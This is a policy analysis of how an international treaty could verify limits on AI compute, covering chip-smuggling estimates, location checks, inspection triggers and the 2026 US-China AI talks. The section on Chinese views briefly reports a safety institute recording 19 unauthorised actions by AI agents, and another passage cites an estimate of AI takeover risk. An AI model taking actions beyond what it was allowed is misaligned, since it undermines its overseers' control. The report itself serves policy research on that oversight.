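They aim to catch activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. That would include a secret repeat of GPT-4's training but not a short experiment on a few hundred chips. They suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. But many violations that matter under a strict agreement would then go undetected, particularly if better algorithms kept reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model.

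Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade them even if inspectors did everything right. The verification layers that depend on people could start soon, but the technical ones need much more development and testing.

### Inspections that nobody has to ask for

Even good evidence is of little use if no government will act on it. Under many treaties, a state that suspects another must formally accuse it before inspectors can visit an undeclared site. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, argues that states rarely make such accusations when the violator has a powerful ally.

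One proposal is to trigger inspections automatically. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that operators volunteer. A large enough anomaly would lead to an inspection of the site without any state having to accuse another. Inspectors would also routinely visit the largest facilities, and states could still request inspections.

The proposal draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspected each other. International inspectorates were common only in treaties with many members, and they used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. A bilateral agreement between the United States and China that used a new international body would therefore depart from precedent. The trigger might still suit such an agreement, because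 either government could accept an inspection as routine without answering a public accusation, and its rival would not have to reveal an intelligence source.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not specify how large an anomaly would have to be to trigger an inspection. If the network checked 1,000 sites every week and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would lead to 520 unnecessary inspections a year. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so the number is manageable, but data centre owners would object to many of the visits. The network would also depend on states for much of its data. A government that built a secret site inside a power station could leave the site's consumption out of its reports.

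Staffing may be difficult too. International inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000–3 million.

### The chips that reached China

American export controls are a practical test of how well governments can track AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have supplied Chinese buyers through other countries.

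Epoch AI estimated how much compute had been diverted to China in two ways. It added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, then scaled the sum up to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each might have sold, which gives a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all China's compute.

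| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk extended the estimate by CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. CNAS (2025) based its estimate partly on 132 online listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

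Most of the uncertainty about how much compute was smuggled into China comes from smuggling that never became public. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detected about a quarter of all smuggling, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. At the top of the resulting range of estimates, smuggling would have supplied most of China's compute.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The prosecutors state in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, and other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did.

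The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China. Still, comparing deliveries with an inventory exposed the gap, much as the IAEA's accounts are meant to expose missing nuclear material.

Trade records have been useful mainly when investigators could compare two countries' figures. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro case. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

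This method works because selling the chips is legal in China, so importers there have little reason to hide them from customs. But under a treaty, a government hiding chips could falsify its own import records.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip could also report its location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends locating a chip by measuring how long it takes to answer a message. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because an owner can fake the signal with equipment costing about $200, and reception is unreliable indoors.

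A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't prepare the answer in advance. The signal has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server over fibre in 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A radio link could carry the signal at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow 750 km. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China, which is nearly 2,000 km away at its closest point.

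An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The method fails if the owner extracts the key and uses it to answer from another machine near the server. A private fibre line with less delay than usual can also fool a verifier that estimates distance from typical internet delays instead of the speed of light.

IAPS expects the system to locate chips to within 10 to 1,000 km and to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the research centre CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km). This may be enough to show that a chip has stayed out of China. It is much less useful for an agreement under which both countries legally own chips, because an undeclared building could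 be a few streets away from a declared one. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond, so the verifier would know that a registered chip was missing but not where it had gone.

By early December 2026, location checks were close to becoming law in the United States. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported AI chips or checking owners' inventories. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

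The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the act's sponsors that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The act may still produce weak checks. The version a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners who know when auditors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors use random and short-notice visits for the same reason.

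Nvidia already has location-checking software called Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the server sends readings to Nvidia, and that the two newest generations of chips can also prove their identity cryptographically. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company disclosed no penalties.

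The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were worth three H100-equivalents, together they would make up only about 1% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI forecasts Nvidia will have sold by the end of 2026. Neither the act nor Nvidia's requirement covers Chinese-made chips or data centres in the United States, so a mutual agreement would need a broader system.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

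In mid-2021 the Chinese government ordered Bitcoin miners to stop, shutting down most of the country's mining industry. Bitcoin miners run machines that make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the winner of each round earns new coins. The network's total computing capacity, or hashrate, is the number of guesses per second. Until the order, China hosted more of it than any other country.

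The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research centre, estimates where cryptocurrency mining takes place. It uses the internet addresses of machines in a sample of mining pools, which combine the work of many miners.

| Share of global hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
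| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The ban quickly removed a large amount of computing from China, but the world's total recovered within about half a year. The global hashrate fell by 38% in June, then rose by 20% over July and August as some Chinese owners moved their machines abroad. By early 2022 it had passed its level before the ban.

The Centre's figures also show China's share of mining jumping from zero in August to 22% in September. If the global total in September was at least as high as in August, machines in China were doing at least a third as much work as in April. The Centre thought it unlikely that miners had built so much hidden capacity in a month. Many had probably kept working through the summer and used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location, so the reported zero was probably wrong.

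The Centre published the September figures in May 2022, eight months later. In Gan's main example, a follower that broke out a year into a pause would need only 8.6 months to catch up, so evidence that arrived this slowly would be almost useless.

Covert cryptocurrency miners used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over small sites. This works for mining because each machine runs almost independently and needs only power and a slow internet connection. Frontier training usually needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, so a hidden site would be larger and easier to find. The difference is smaller for inference, and it will shrink for training if developers get better at training models across many small sites. Mining machines can't be used for AI because they perform only one kind of calculation.

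In one respect, AI is harder to monitor than Bitcoin mining, because a secret training run produces no public record. Anyone can estimate Bitcoin's global hashrate from public data, so outsiders could see it fall in June.

### What share a treaty should expect to miss

Neither record supports a treaty that works only if less than 1% of the world's compute stays hidden. If inspectors failed to find 23% of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, the missed chips would equal 0.75% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which is Plan A's median. If they missed 42%, the share would be 1.4%, the plan's high end. These figures exclude any chips that China made itself and chose to hide.

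A treaty could do better than export controls. During the smuggling, American export officials could check only a few sites in China, and only with the Chinese government's consent. Many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners could declare them. Owners might still hide them to protect their suppliers, so an amnesty for past smuggling would make the first declarations more complete.

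But in both records, private companies were evading a government. Under a treaty, the government itself might be hiding the chips, and it would control its grid, its customs records and the people who might talk. It would also have less need to scatter the chips over small sites.

On this evidence, negotiators should plan for several per cent of the world's compute to be undeclared at first, and perhaps 10% or more of one party's. Limits on growth could work despite that much error, but very deep cuts could not, because the hidden chips would make up too much of the remaining compute. The parties could begin with a shallow cut and agree to deeper ones as inspectors traced more of the chips listed in manufacturers' sales records.

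## The US-China talks of 2026

Before 2026, the United States and China had last held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 their presidents met three times, and the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government reported any agreement to limit compute or training, or to verify such a limit.

### What each government reported

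| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | A fact sheet mainly about trade | The presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, late September | An incident channel, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November | An incident channel, and an AI dialogue in November |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | No statement published by 20 November | More cooperation on AI, which must stay under human control |

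On 19 May, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry discussed the planned dialogue, according to Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the US government issued no matching announcement. Neither side's account mentioned US export controls on chips, and the US trade representative said the two sides hadn't discussed them, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce*.

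US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, but didn't explain publicly how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Both governments announced the channel six days later, after the Washington summit. China's one-page statement gave little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

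The two governments also differed over what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, China's state news agency, still described Xi as talking about "artificial intelligence" in November.

By the middle of that month the channel was not yet working, and the governments relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying he also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

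Even a finished channel might carry little information. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has more authority over its companies but divides the work among several agencies. As planned, the channel would warn each government only of what the other knew and chose to report, though it could later carry questions about a suspected breakout.

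In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement contains this agreement. It would also be hard to check, because detailed rules for AI in weapons would face what Harack expects to be severe political obstacles.

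### Turning a goal into a claim that a rival can check

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European authors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past US-China cooperation and discuss how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and note that the methods vary in maturity.

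The claim "we are slowing down dangerous training" is too vague to check. A better one would be "no training run at this site used more than 10²⁶ FLOP last quarter". This example is not from the paper, but it shows how the three approaches could divide the work.

Oversight depends on inspectors with the right to read the site's job records and question its staff. At a third of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 42 million H100-hours, or 17.5 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. At full speed it would take only 14 million H100-hours, so a cautious inspector would investigate every job above that level. The operator could still hide a long run by splitting it into several jobs. The records would also show the inspector what the site's researchers were working on.

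A proof-based check, such as a zero-knowledge proof that a run stayed under the limit, would reveal much less. But the proof would cover only the runs the operator submitted. Proving that there were no other runs is much harder, and Harack lists proving a negative among the main challenges of AI verification.

Equipment such as network taps and power meters could fill that gap. In Cankaya's design, the records show which hardware performed each pass through a model and when. A verifier could add up a site's work and look for chip-hours that no declared run accounts for. But the equipment is unfinished and would cover only declared sites.

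Which tools engineers should build also depends on the claim being verified. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests other claims, such as that a company is using only a model that has passed certain safety tests. Some tools work for several claims and others for just one, so Amodo has asked governments and developers which claims matter most.

### Whether to slow down together

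Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks developers should probably slow down now. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He wants the time used to build the security and governance needed to stop later, and he supports international coordination. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a slowdown by one country alone wouldn't work and outlines a verified slowdown that follows a frightening incident.

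*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was constrained too.

The Trump administration rejects a slowdown. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead shouldn't open up to its rival. His adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected slowing down and that nobody could verify its promises, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Vice President Vance was less definite. When asked about a pause, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*).

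Sacks is right that the tools for checking workloads aren't ready, but some verification may still be possible without them. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let operators switch the data centres back on, so a pause is much more expensive without them.

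Another view is that the United States could slow down without China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on compute or methods would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it.

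A rough calculation supports this for a year or two. Suppose American developers halved the compute they used for research. With the diminishing returns Gan assumes, they would work at 71% of their former speed and lose about 3.5 months of progress in a year. If China advanced at the Americans' former speed, a lead of 6.5 months would disappear after about 22 months. Trump puts the lead at a year or more, which would last at least 41 months. The actual time depends on how much China slows down when it has less to copy.

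*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the official talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not become arms control. Each country would then keep its own safety rules, which already differ. *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, in The Indian Express, reports that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory. Such parallel work could make models safer in both countries without a deal, but it would give neither government much evidence about the other's compute.

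### Views from China

Chinese officials and scholars mostly support talks and say much less about limits. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing security conference in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in *Foreign Policy* that dialogue couldn't end the rivalry but could help the two countries manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep competition from turning into a crisis. Xiao sees growing agreement between American and Chinese laboratories that safety is important, and lists the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai among those who discuss safety publicly.

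Xiao's colleague Dong Ting addresses the same problem of evidence as the verification researchers. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites these actions as a sign of how hard capable systems are to control. Fudan University (2026) considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and says the May summit gave talks on AI a more pragmatic framework.

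Other Chinese commentators argued before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. A freeze at current levels would do that, since the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Chinese support for dialogue is therefore weak evidence that China would accept a mutual cut, particularly one by equal percentages.

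### Chip controls as leverage

Washington could offer to relax its export controls and allow China more chips in return for limits on training or for access to data centres. But many American supporters of the controls want to keep them for a different purpose. In Amodei's plan for pacing, they help preserve a lead large enough for American developers to slow down safely.

Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington made the same argument, but none had a clear answer when asked how large the lead would have to be. Qian concludes that fear of China could become a permanent reason not to regulate the pace of AI. Using the controls to keep a lead also conflicts with using them to bargain, because the United States can't trade away a restriction it needs for its lead.

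Beijing seems to care about American export controls. An economist at the bank Natixis told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the spiral of new restrictions (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). China has leverage too, including its own export controls on rare earths. American leverage may shrink as Huawei makes more chips, and Chinese commentators expect that further curbs would speed up China's self-sufficiency. MacCarthy and Schonander favor keeping export controls out of the AI talks.

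The administration has shown little sign of offering such a trade. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. That week Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He did not make the sale conditional on anything China might do in return.

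A trade of chips for inspections would also be harder for the United States to reverse than for China. China could expel the inspectors in a day, but the United States couldn't recall the chips. A sale of 500,000 H100-equivalents would equal about 3% of what the United States was due to add in 2026, but it would raise China's stock at the end of 2025 by a quarter. Renting China the same capacity in a third country would be easier to undo, but the November rule restricts that kind of access.

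### Preparations before a deal

Much of the preparatory work doesn't depend on a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Its proposals include a verification consortium and a fully verifiable data centre, where outsiders could check all the computing.

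| Preparation | Who would do it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments | Agreed, but not working in mid-November |
| Joint guidelines and verification measures | Both governments | Recommended by IFP |
| Shared technical capacity for verification | Countries with national AI institutes | Recommended by IFP |
| Verification consortium and fully verifiable data centre | Governments and researchers | Proposed by IFP |
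| Tools for checking workloads | Amodo and other researchers | Under way, not ready to deploy |
| American system for reporting AI incidents | The administration's Superintelligence Force | In development, without regulatory power |

Only the tools and the two incident systems are clearly under way. Money is an obstacle to the rest. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISSI, the main US agency for testing AI, at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's institute. CAISSI's whole budget would buy 375 of Nvidia's B300 chips at Epoch AI's rough price, so a verifiable data centre of any significant size would need new funding.

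### A first reciprocal step

In 1988, American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. This Joint Verification Experiment did not require either side to give up a weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, treat it as a precedent for AI and consider verification research suitable for rivals to work on together.

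For compute, each country could set aside a cluster of perhaps 1,000 chips and let the other attach its monitoring equipment. The host would run open-weight models on the cluster and secretly attempt some forbidden training. If the equipment detected 29 attempts in a row, the other country could be about 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of attempts of that kind. That 90% is the bottom of the IAEA's range for its most sensitive material. The trial would also show how often permitted work set off an alarm. Neither country would have to slow down, and either could leave the trial at any time.

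The experiment would expose few secrets about models, because it would use ones that anyone can download. The clusters could use Nvidia's H200s, which the United States already licenses for sale to some Chinese buyers, so the experiment would also reveal little about American hardware. Each side would learn how the other's monitoring worked and which tricks it missed, and could later use that knowledge to cheat. If China brought its own chips, it would also reveal how well they and their software performed.

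A larger step would be for each country to declare one big data centre and let the other count the chips. If the United States chose Colossus 2 and China chose Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, the declarations would cover about 8% of American compute and 4% of Chinese compute. The United States would reveal the layout of one of its most important AI sites, and China might have to explain where its chips came from. The inspectors would also learn how far off outside estimates were, which both governments would need to know before negotiating a cut.
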